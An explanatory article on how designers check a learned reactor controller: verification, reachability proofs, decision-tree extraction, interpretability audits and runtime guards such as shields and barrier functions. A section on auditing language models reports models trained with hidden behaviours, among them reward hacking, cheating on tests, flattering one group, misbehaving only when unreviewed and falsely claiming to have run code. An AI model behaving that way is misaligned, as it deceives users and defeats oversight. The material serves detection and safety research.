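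The same check exposes a controller that relies on the pump-trip alarm, because the inputs with low flow include some with the alarm off. It also exposes a controller that holds the rods only when the flow readings are perfectly steady, a fault that no session in the simulator could reveal. A controller with a fault triggered only by a valid digital signature can't pass either, because a false statement has no correct proof, but the proof attempt would probably run out of time without finding the signature.

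Some of the violations will involve physically impossible states. The designers can exclude those inputs from the range or train the controller to hold the rods in those states, which won't reduce power output if the states never occur.

### Bounding and splitting

A real network has several layers, so nobody can solve it with a line of algebra. The function that each unit applies to its sum is usually ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. A *verifier*, a program that attempts such proofs, can push a whole range of inputs through the network. Take a very small network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and this output:

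y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

Suppose the controller holds the rods whenever y is at least 0. If x is negative, y equals x + 1, and otherwise y equals 1. So y always lies between 0 and 1, and the controller always holds the rods.

The simplest method, *interval bounds*, calculates the smallest and largest value of each term separately. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This fails to prove that y is at least 0. To reach −1, x would have to be −1 in the first term and 1 in the second, but interval bounds ignore that both terms use the same x.

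Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem:

| Range of x | ReLU(x + 1) | ReLU(x) | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |

The two halves together give bounds of 0 to 2. The upper bound is still too high, but the lower bound proves the rule.

A verifier can get tighter bounds by keeping formulas in x instead of plain numbers. When x is between 0 and 1, both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged, so y = (x + 1) − x = 1 exactly. Where a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, the verifier bounds its output between two straight lines. Engineers call this method *linear bound propagation*.

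The verifier can also split on the units themselves. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off. Once the verifier has fixed every unit as on or off, only linear formulas remain, and standard methods can solve those exactly. But the small reactor network described earlier, with two layers of 64 units, has 2¹²⁸ on/off patterns, or about 3 × 10³⁸. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies the exponential growth in the number of patterns as the main limit on this approach.

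### From Reluplex to current verifiers

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced an algorithm that delays the splitting. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the algorithm solves the linear parts while temporarily allowing a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input. It then corrects the inconsistencies and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), it can often ignore many of the ReLUs, which cause most of the difficulty.

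The test case was ACAS Xu, a version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype used 45 networks, each with 300 units. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and outputs one of five turning advisories. These networks were about ten times as large as any that earlier methods could analyse.

Verifiers have become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of these proofs. Its main track contained 3,373 problems, and each problem was to determine whether one network obeys one rule over one range of inputs. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164, or 94%, with 1,982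 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The best verifiers all combined linear bound propagation with splitting.

The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same network for the previous year. Its size can mislead, because each problem for this network concerns small changes to a single picture, sometimes to a single pixel, while the reactor's designers need a proof for every combination of readings in the specification. The closest problems in the competition require proofs over a control system's whole range of states. They have two to six state variables and use networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

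The reactor network is only slightly larger, with 5,059 weights, and it is smaller than an ACAS Xu network, which has about 13,000 parameters. A proof of the action rule therefore looks feasible, although the number of inputs could still make it difficult. Cutting each input into ten ranges produces 100,000 boxes to check for five inputs and 10 billion for ten. Verifiers avoid most of these boxes by splitting only where the bounds are too loose, but nobody can tell in advance how many will remain. Even on image classifiers trained to make proofs easier, α,β-CROWN left 5% of 60,000 problems unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

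### Following the network and the plant together

To prove the outcome rule, a verifier starts with every state a run might start in, calculates every state the plant could be in one step later, and repeats. The result is the *reachable set*.

Consider a simplified reactor in which x is how far the fuel is above or below its usual temperature, in °C. Each minute the controller removes a fifth of x, and disturbances add or subtract up to 10 °C:

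next x = x − 0.2x + d, with d between −10 and 10

The fuel is too hot if x exceeds 60, and a run can start with x anywhere from −20 to 20. A careful calculation combines x − 0.2x into 0.8x. A cruder one ignores the fact that the controller's correction depends on x, as interval bounds did with the two ReLUs. For the first minute, it allows any correction from −4 to 4, whatever x is.

| Minute | Careful calculation | Crude calculation |
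|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 to 20 | −20 to 20 |
| 1 | −26 to 26 | −34 to 34 |
| 2 | −30.8 to 30.8 | −50.8 to 50.8 |
| 3 | −34.6 to 34.6 | −71.0 to 71.0 |

The crude ranges are *over-approximations*, meaning they include every state the plant can reach and some it can't. If an over-approximation contains no unsafe state, the plant can't reach one. But by minute 3 the crude range includes temperatures above the limit, so the calculation can't prove the rule, even though the fuel is in no danger. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that a controller is unsafe. To settle the question, the designers need either a tighter calculation that proves the rule or an actual run that breaks it.

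The careful calculation can also prove safety for an unlimited time. If x is between −50 and 50, the next value is at most 0.8 × 50 + 10 = 50 and at least −50. A set of states that the system cannot leave once inside is called an *invariant*. Every run starts inside this one, so x always stays between −50 and 50. Such a proof would rule out even a fault that appears only after a week at low power. In a real plant, the proof also has to cover the time between control actions.

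In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) tested four verifiers on 12 simulated control tasks, the largest with 12 state variables. One of the verifiers, CORA, proved the specification in 14 of its 23 cases, found violations in seven and left two undecided. One undecided case was a spacecraft-docking controller trained by reinforcement learning. Its simulated runs looked stable, but the calculated range of states kept growing, as in the crude column above. CORA also proved that a controller could balance a pole on a cart, but only after the starting ranges of all four variables were cut to 40% of their original width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original starting states.

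In another aircraft task, the verifier had to show that two aircraft stay at least 100 feet apart vertically when a pilot follows the network's advice. Proofs about the advice alone, like those for ACAS Xu, don't cover the pilot's response. For an aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA proved the separation if the pilot always responds with a middling acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst acceleration the advice permits.

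The training method can make a controller easier to verify. Sasaki and colleagues compared two controllers that steer a robot around an obstacle. Verification with CORA took 412 seconds for the controller trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and 2.3 seconds for the one trained on sets of nearby states instead of single states.

No verifier can settle every case. A plant that changes continuously but also switches between modes, as a reactor does when a pump trips, is a *hybrid system*. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1995 result that exact reachability is *undecidable* for sufficiently general hybrid systems, meaning that no program can always give the right answer. A particular plant may still have an easy proof, as the simplified reactor does.

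### Repairing a controller that fails

If a proof fails because the controller really is unsafe, someone has to change it. Retraining can introduce new faults elsewhere, and blocking the last action before the violation may come too late, as when a car is already going too fast to stop. Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, uses the failed reachability calculation to find where the controller should have acted differently.

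The method needs a controller that divides its states into a finite number of box-shaped cells and takes one action throughout each cell. Suppose a controller like this runs the reactor, and the calculation shows that the fuel can overheat three minutes after a pump trip. ReachECO first tries other actions at the last step before the violation. If none of them keeps the fuel cool, it goes back a step and looks for an action there that keeps the fuel cool through the third minute. It might find that inserting the rods one minute after the trip is early enough.

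ReachECO then must combine all these repairs into one controller. If two repairs require different actions in the same cell, it goes further back and looks for another repair. It changes the affected cells and resumes the reachability calculation from the earliest step the changes could affect. Kresse and colleagues prove that this process always ends, either with a controller that is safe in the model or with the answer "unknown".

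ReachECO was tested on three simulated tasks. In the first, a car must not hit a slower car ahead. The starting states covered about 96% of those from which braking could still prevent a crash. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved each one safe for an unlimited time. When it was given advance information about which states made a crash unavoidable, the repair took 2 seconds on average and changed 8% of the cells. Without that information, and with full braking as the only alternative action, it took 19 seconds and changed 13%. Retraining the same kind of controller on its failures until a proof succeeded changed 97% of the cells.

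In a docking task, the method repaired three spacecraft controllers. The one with the most unsafe behaviour needed changes to 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

In the third task, steering a car, the original controller broke no rule in 1,000 sampled runs, but the reachability calculation found a possible violation after three steps. Kresse and colleagues say this may have been a rare failure that the samples missed or a product of the over-approximation. The sampled runs can't show which, because by the rule of three, 1,000 runs without a violation rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, after which the proof succeeded.

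The repair changes no other cells, so any earlier test session that never entered a changed cell would run the same way again. The reactor's designers would need to repeat only the sessions that did enter one, whereas after retraining they would need to repeat them all.

These are small systems, and Kresse and colleagues call scaling to more state variables the most important challenge ahead. The search also takes a lot of computation when the mistake lies many steps before the violation, and each new plant needs its own method for calculating over-approximations. An ordinary neural network doesn't have such cells, so the reactor's designers would have to choose a suitable type of controller before training.

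### What a proof takes for granted

A verifier checks only the rule it receives, so a proof can succeed even if the rule leaves out the cold start. The proof can also miss the cold start if the range of inputs is too narrow. For example, if the designers check the weighted-sum controller only from 311 °C upwards, its sum at low flow is always at least 1.05, and the proof succeeds.

The network receives sensor readings, so a proof about the network covers only those readings. The designers should therefore include the margin for meter error in the rule they prove, but no margin helps if the meter sticks at 100%. A proof about outcomes also depends on the plant's equations. If these assume that coolant flows evenly through the core, the proof doesn't cover a blocked channel.

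**Rounding** can also mean that a proof doesn't hold for the real plant. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers round after each calculation, and two machines that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results. In the 2026 competition, the organisers reran every claimed counterexample on one fixed version of the software and put those that broke the rule only within a tolerance of 0.0001 in a separate class. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could still give different results on another system. For the reactor, the designers can require the network's score for "hold" to exceed its score for "withdraw" by more than the largest possible rounding error. The controllers that Kresse and colleagues repaired avoid rounding errors in the network itself because they run as exact digital circuits.

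Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and a new verifier did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug. The organisers want every verifier to eventually output its proof so that a separate program can check it.

### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes this approach for AI systems in general. Like the reactor proof, a *guaranteed safe* system would need a mathematical model of the world the system acts in, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model.

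Critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the standards for AI systems should be at least as strict. AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical, because people use them in dangerous settings or give them more capability and autonomy. Above some level of risk or capability, Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to bear the burden of demonstrating safety, with evidence that justifies high confidence. They also think research could plausibly make such guarantees practical, and that systems with guarantees could compete with systems without them.

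The main objection is that nobody can model the world well enough. The physics of a reactor is well understood, but a system that writes software or advises people affects the world through what people do next, which no equations predict. A proof based on a wrong model is not reliable evidence about the real world, and the word "guaranteed" could lead people to trust it more than they would trust a test.

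One reply is that a model doesn't have to predict what will happen, as long as its bounds are wide enough to include it. The simplified reactor allowed for any disturbance of up to 10 °C a minute, whatever the cause. But wider bounds make the proof harder. If disturbances can reach D degrees a minute, the fuel can drift up to 5D degrees from its usual temperature, so with a limit of 60 degrees, the proof works only if D is at most 12. If the engineers can guarantee only that D is at most 15, the proof fails.

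The dispute therefore depends on whether bounds wide enough to be true are also narrow enough for a useful system to pass. For a reactor, engineers can measure how fast fuel heats up and add a safety margin. The objection is much stronger for a system that advises millions of people, because it is hard to see what the corresponding quantity would be or how anyone would measure it.

Defenders can also point out that simulator testing depends on a model too, often with unstated assumptions. A proof's assumptions must be explicit, so engineers can monitor them in operation and switch to a simpler backup controller if, say, a disturbance exceeds 10 °C.

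The work may come to take less effort. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used an AI coding assistant to build the verifier Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition and was not among the eight verifiers that gave wrong answers. Better verifiers will still need a world model, and someone will have to check its bounds against measurements. Most of those measurements come from normal operation, even for a reactor.

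## Reading the learned rule from the controller's internals

A proof shows whether the controller obeys a written rule. If the reactor's network fails the check, the verifier can return a set of readings at which the network withdraws the rods, but the designers still don't know what rule it follows instead. They can try to find out in three ways: by measuring how much each input affects the action, fitting a readable program to the network's decisions, or studying the numbers inside the network as it runs.

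### Which inputs change the action

*Sensitivity analysis* changes one input, keeps the others fixed and records what happens to the output. For example, the weighted-sum controller holds the rods when u + (T − 310)/20 is above 1. Each extra degree adds 0.05 to the sum, so a 20-degree rise changes it as much as the drop from normal to low flow. The 60% rule gives no reason for temperature to matter this much, and the designers can measure the effect in any state, including those visited during training.

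Small changes reveal less when a controller has a sharp threshold. At low flow and 330 °C, the original learned rule still holds the rods if the coolant is a degree warmer or cooler. The designers have to lower the temperature reading to 310 °C before the action changes. They can do this without simulating a cold start because the network produces an action for any readings they feed it.

Changing one input at a time can miss a rule that either of two inputs can trigger. Suppose that at low flow the controller holds the rods in place if the coolant is hotter than 310 °C *or* the pump-trip alarm is on. After a pump trip at full power, both conditions are true, so the rods stay in place if the designers change only the temperature or only the alarm. Neither input seems to matter, but in a cold start both conditions are false, and the controller withdraws the rods. Changing inputs in pairs would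 reveal the rule.

The designers can use the analysis to decide which inputs to ask about. High sensitivity isn't a fault in itself, since there may be good reasons for the controller to use temperature when raising power.

### Fitting a decision tree to the network

A *decision tree* is a set of yes/no tests, such as "is flow below 60%?", that lead to an action. *Policy extraction* fits a tree or another readable program to a network's decisions. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER, which works like this:

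1. Run the network in the simulator and record each state with the action the network chose.
2. Give each state a weight: the return expected from the network's own action minus the return expected from the worst action.
3. Draw a sample of the records in proportion to their weights and fit a tree to it.
4. Run the tree in the simulator, record what the network would have done in each state the tree reached, and add these records to the rest.
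5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the tree that performs best.

The weights focus the tree on states where the choice of action makes a large difference. If holding the rods after a pump trip is worth 90 points and withdrawing them is worth 40, that state has a weight of 50. In steady running, where the actions might be worth 98, 97 and 96, the weight is 2.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
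|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Without the weights, a tree needed 7,967 nodes to reach the same score on Atari Pong. Even a tree with 769 nodes is hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can always list the tests behind a single decision in such a tree, but can't work through the calculation unaided. A computer can still check every path from low flow to "withdraw", which is usually much quicker than proving the same rule for a network.

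Two controllers can get the same score but behave differently. The simplified Pong tree scored perfectly over 50 games, but verification showed that it could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The original network handled that case correctly, although Bastani and colleagues couldn't say whether the network had other faults.

### Two trees that fit the same log

Suppose the designers extract a tree from the reactor controller with the original learned rule. They record 1,000 minutes in which operators wanted more power: 980 at normal flow and 20 at low flow, all 20 with coolant above 310 °C. Two trees match every decision in this log:

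- if flow is below 60%, hold; otherwise withdraw
- if flow is below 60% and the coolant is hotter than 310 °C, hold; otherwise withdraw

The temperature test doesn't improve the fit, so the fitting algorithm will normally return the shorter tree. That tree represents the intended rule, and the designers would wrongly conclude that the controller had learned it. Step 4 of VIPER doesn't help, because the tree starts its runs from the same conditions as the network did.

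The designers therefore have to query the network in the disagreement region. They could generate 500 sets of readings with flow below 60% and temperatures spread evenly over the specification's range, 20 to 330 °C. About 468 of these would be at 310 °C or cooler.

| States | Number | Matches, tree without temperature | Matches, tree with temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log, normal flow | 980 | 980 | 980 |
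| Log, low flow, above 310 °C | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Queries, low flow, above 310 °C | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Queries, low flow, 310 °C or cooler | 468 | 0 | 468 |

They should vary every other input too, or a rule that depends on the alarm won't appear in the tree. Some of the combinations will be physically impossible and can clutter the tree with branches that never matter.

### What a fidelity score can hide

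*Fidelity* is the share of states in which the extracted program chooses the same action as the network. On the training log, both trees have a fidelity of 100%. If 1 minute in 10,000 of real operation falls in the disagreement region, the shorter tree still has a fidelity of 99.99% over all of real operation. Designers should report fidelity separately for each row of the table, including rows for cases that rarely occur.

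Bastani and colleagues show that how often a policy agrees with an expert, on average, can be a poor guide to how much reward it earns. In a small artificial task, one policy copies the expert at every step except one and earns nothing, while another differs from the expert at nearly every step and earns almost the full reward.

Pruning a tree to make it readable carries the same risk. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) prunes extracted trees and measures readability by the number of end points. If the reactor's designers judged each cut by its effect on ordinary sessions, they would remove the temperature test, because those sessions run just as well without it.

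Other simplified copies of networks have the same weakness. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models to match opening and closing brackets, then simplified part of each model's calculation. One simplified version agreed with the original on nearly 100% of predictions for familiar bracket patterns but often disagreed on new ones, where the original remained almost perfect. A different simplification slightly outperformed the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training. This second error, which the shorter reactor tree also makes, is worse for a safety check because the copy looks better than the model it stands for.

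### Finding a goal inside the network

The third approach looks for *features*, patterns in a network's internal values that track something people can name. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network of 3.5 million weights that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach cheese that was always near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. Three distances in the maze predicted which it would do with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

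About halfway through its calculation, the network represents the maze as 128 grids of numbers, called channels. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in which the high values tracked the cheese's location. To check that the network used these channels, they replaced the values in them with those from another maze. The network's most likely move at a fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 numbers often sent the network towards a spot the researchers had chosen.

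The reactor's designers could run a similar test. They would look for a unit that tracks coolant temperature, then replace its value during a pump trip with the value it had in a cool run at normal flow. If the controller withdraws the rods, the designers have found the temperature condition without simulating a cold start.

Finding one such unit doesn't show that there are no others. In the mazes, moving the real cheese redirected the network more reliably than editing all 11 channels did, so other parts of the network must also help it find cheese. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that reports state how much of a network the search covered, instead of claiming that a mechanism doesn't exist. It also describes three teams that successively proposed explanations for networks trained on an algebra task. Each later team found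 all the earlier explanations incomplete.

### Audits when nobody knows what to look for

In the maze, the researchers knew the network's two likely goals. Audits of language models give some idea of what happens without that knowledge. In a 2025 exercise, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how training scored its answers, and asked four teams to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded.

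Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid admitting it. Another language model questioned each target and then made ten guesses, succeeding if at least one was correct. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many varied openings for the target to continue. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%.

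The best three tools didn't use the models' internals. Tools that used them raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it by almost 4 points on the hardest. They made a large difference in some cases. For a model biased against AI regulation, a tool that splits internal values into nameable features raised the investigator's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. For a model that tried to cheat on programming tests, the same tool found features about programming problems, but the investigator didn't guess what they meant.

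One behaviour is particularly relevant to the reactor because it depends on a condition. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped to find this. Most of them read the model's internal values while it answered 50 general questions, which may never have met the condition. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation did help. It produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator followed that up and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

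Every model in the test had a planted behaviour, so these success rates would probably be lower in an audit where nobody knows whether there is anything to find. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) uses a stricter set-up, in which the auditor has no list of possible behaviours and the model may have none. However, the investigator in *AuditBench* was a fairly small model, and stronger ones may make better use of the tools.

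Unlike these auditors, the reactor's designers know which action is forbidden. They only need to find the conditions that trigger it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this situation by briefly retraining a model on examples that openly show the unwanted behaviour, while letting training change only a small random share of the adjustable weights. A model that already has the behaviour under some condition should pick it up faster than one that doesn't.

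Kane and colleagues tested this on five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. Ten standard ways of provoking the behaviour failed to tell the two models in a pair apart, but retraining 5% of the weights did so for all five pairs. In a publicly available model known to claim falsely that it had run code, retraining 5% produced 64% as much of that behaviour as retraining all the adjustable weights. For two behaviours that the model wasn't known to have, the figure was 0%. They haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit, and they tested only language models. For a network as small as the reactor's, direct queries are simpler.

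### Whether the faulty part must already be at work

Inspection may be able to find faults before the conditions that trigger them arise. *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, a forum discussion, quotes a version of this hopeful argument from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. The reasoning is that training improves only the parts of a network that do something during training. A part that never runs during training can't have learned to do anything clever, so a capable failure would have to use parts that did run.

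The weighted-sum controller fits this argument well. Its temperature term contributes to every decision to trip the pump, and sensitivity analysis on training states is enough to find it. But the analysis doesn't reveal the fault, because the term gives the right answer every time during training. The designers see the problem only when they calculate what the term would do at 280 °C. One reply in the discussion accepts that any mechanism that operates in new conditions must already operate in training, but denies that it will still serve the same goal.

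The argument also concerns capable failures, and withdrawing a rod takes no skill. Suppose one unit in the network computes

ReLU(u + (310 − T)/100 − 1)

After a pump trip, u is 1 and T is above 310, so the unit's output is 0. At normal flow, u is 0 and the output is also 0 unless the coolant is below 210 °C, which we assume never happened in training. The unit is therefore off in every training state. While it is off, small changes to its weights don't affect the controller's output, so the reward never adjusts them and they keep their random starting values. In a cold start at 280 °C, the unit switches on with a value of 0.3. If its connection to "withdraw" happens to be strong, the controller withdraws the rods. The parts of the controller that were trained to raise power from cool conditions can then keep raising it competently.

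The designers can guard against this by listing the units that stayed off throughout training and working out which readings would switch them on. This is practical for the reactor controller's 128 units but not for a network with millions.

Deliberately planted faults are harder to find, and according to the same reply, there is very little hope of finding an arbitrary one by inspection before anyone has seen its trigger. Barez and colleagues warn that the inspection tools can fail too, because features identified from a network's behaviour on training data may respond unreliably to unfamiliar inputs, the ones that worry the designers.

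### Training a readable controller from the start

If the tree itself runs the reactor, its fidelity to a network no longer matters. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) train trees directly from reward in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. Their trees averaged about 50 nodes and performed about as well as neural networks in most test tasks, whereas small trees extracted from networks often did much worse than the original networks. Vos and Verwer (2024) also train trees directly in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* and report results competitive with extraction.

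How much performance a readable policy loses depends on the task. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, fitted about 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear formulas and tiny networks, to the decisions of larger networks. On simple control tasks, the small policies almost always matched the originals. On simulated robots and Atari games, they performed worse on average, and none could solve Seaquest, a game whose state has 180 variables. The number of state variables was the best predictor of how quickly someone could work through a good policy's decision. A reactor controller with ten sensors is closer to the simple tasks, so a readable version may lose little performance.

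*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a case of goal misgeneralisation that researchers found by reading the agent's decision tree. The agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava, and the goal and the lava each stayed in the same position in every training episode. The tree showed that the agent had learned a rule too narrow for other layouts. Tests confirmed that it got stuck when the goal or the lava moved, and the researchers then retrained it with varied positions.

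A tree trained in the reactor's original simulator could still learn the wrong rule, but a reviewer could see the test for 310 °C and question it. The rule "Hold while the pump-trip alarm is on" would be easier to miss because it looks sensible to anyone thinking about pump trips. To catch it, the reviewer has to compare each test in the tree with the specification, which refers to flow but not to an alarm.

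## Guarding the controller in operation

If the designers can't rule out an unwanted rule, they can still stop the controller from acting on it. A *guard* is a separate, simpler mechanism that checks each action the controller proposes and replaces any that hasn't been shown to be safe. Engineers also call this *runtime assurance*.

The simplest guard for the reactor is one line of code that holds the rods whenever the controller proposes "withdraw" and flow is below 60%. In the cold start, it blocks the withdrawal that the controller proposes at 48% flow. The guard doesn't use the coolant temperature or anything inside the network, so nobody has to find the learned rule first, and it works just as well on a controller that relies on the pump-trip alarm or on unnaturally steady readings.

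### Removing forbidden actions

This kind of guard is called a *shield*. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places to put one. If it is placed before the controller, the shield removes unsafe actions from the controller's options, like the earlier block on "withdraw" at low flow. If it is placed after the controller, it replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

Many networks give each action a probability. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) defines a function S(s, a) that is 1 if action a is safe in state s and 0 if it isn't. The shielded policy is then:

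π(a | s) × S(s, a) / Z

where Z is the total probability of the safe actions. Suppose the network gives "insert" 0.1, "hold" 0.2 and "withdraw" 0.7. With "withdraw" removed, Z is 0.3, so "insert" gets 1/3 and "hold" gets 2/3. If no action is safe, a default policy takes over.

A shield can also calculate risks several moves ahead. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested one on a two-player version of the video game Snake. The shield blocked moves with a higher risk of collision. Calculating the risk up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. A very strict shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight risk, which gave the opponent time to win.

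### When the guard acts too late

Suppose the controller withdraws several rods during a start-up at 65% flow, which the flow guard allows. Then a pump trips and flow falls to 40%. The guard blocks any further withdrawal, but the rods are already out, and the fuel is 10 °C below its limit and warming by 12 °C a minute.

If each minute of inserting rods slows the warming by 4 °C a minute, the fuel will warm by 8 °C in the first minute and 4 °C in the second, then stop warming. This 12 °C rise takes it 2 °C over the limit even if the controller reacts at once. The last chance to prevent this was before the trip, when the guard allowed the final withdrawals.

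Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues explain in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) that a state near a limit can still be within it even though every action from that state leads outside. A guard therefore has to keep the plant inside a smaller set of states, called a *control-invariant* set, from which some sequence of actions always keeps it safe.

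### Handing over to a simpler controller

The *Simplex architecture* pairs the learned controller with a backup controller that engineers understand well. For the reactor, the backup could insert the rods until the power is low enough for even a weak flow to cool the fuel. A switch chooses between them each minute:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The switch calculates the state that the plant would reach, allowing for disturbances such as a pump trip.
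3. It simulates the backup controller from that state.
4. If the backup keeps the fuel below its limit and brings the plant to a condition it can maintain, the proposed action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

If an action fails the check, the backup can still keep the system safe, because the previous minute's action passed. In the example above, the switch would have rejected the last withdrawals at 65% flow, since a pump trip would have left the backup too little time. The requirement to end in a condition the backup can maintain is essential. Beja-Battais and colleagues used a 30-minute forecast without this requirement, so it carried no guarantee.

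Engineers can also work out the safe set in advance, which makes each check faster. Hamilton and colleagues note that such a set is difficult to define without making it too conservative.

### Limiting how fast the plant approaches a limit

A *control barrier function* can correct an action gradually instead of switching controllers. It is a number h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. In *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), the guard must keep this inequality true at every moment:

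dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is how fast h changes, and α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. For the reactor, let h be how many °C the fuel is below its temperature limit, and let α(h) be 0.5h per minute.

| Fuel temperature | What the inequality requires |
|---|---|
| 20 °C below the limit | warm by at most 10 °C a minute |
| 4 °C below | warm by at most 2 °C a minute |
| at the limit | no warming |
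| 4 °C above | cool by at least 2 °C a minute |

If the fuel starts 20 °C below its limit, after t minutes it is still at least 20e^(−0.5t) °C below. This minimum margin is 7.4 °C after two minutes and never reaches zero. If noise or an error in the model pushes the fuel temperature over the limit, enforcing the same inequality brings it back down toward the limit.

The guard then chooses the permitted action closest to the controller's proposal, by solving:

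minimise ½(u − k)² subject to the inequality

where k is the proposed action and u is the action carried out. If the controller asks for a rod speed that would warm the fuel by 12 °C a minute when the limit is 10, the guard slows the rods just enough. With only three commands to choose from, it would have to hold them.

The guarantee requires that every state has at least one available action that satisfies the inequality. After the pump trip above, the fuel is 10 °C below its limit, so the inequality allows it to warm by at most 5 °C a minute, but even inserting the rods leaves it warming by 8 °C a minute. The designers would need a more cautious h that also accounts for how fast the fuel is warming.

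### Flight tests on a fighter jet

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a guard of this kind on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. They believe it was the first control barrier function used on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Their guard continually simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and blends its commands with the pilot's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

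λ is close to 0 when the simulated turn stays far from every limit, and rises to 1 when it only just stays within them.

In September 2024, a pilot tried to break the limits over five flights. The guard kept the aircraft between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, although in one test the g-force exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. The guard's simplified model of the aircraft did not allow for such an overshoot. A margin like the one for meter error in the reactor's rule would fix this.

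The guard supervised a human pilot, so the flights did not test how a learned controller behaves when guarded. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes tests in April 2026 that put an outside developer's autonomous agent on the same aircraft and tried safety rules meant to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users. Kohler gives no results for the rules. Test pilots also still act as a guard, flying on board so that they can disengage the AI agent if necessary, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026).

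### A separate shutdown system

An independent shutdown system has its own sensors and means of stopping the reactor, such as dropping the emergency rods. It takes no commands from the controller or the guard. Because it stops the reaction much faster than inserting rods step by step would, it might have saved the fuel after the pump trip at 65% flow. It also stops power generation, so it is a last resort.

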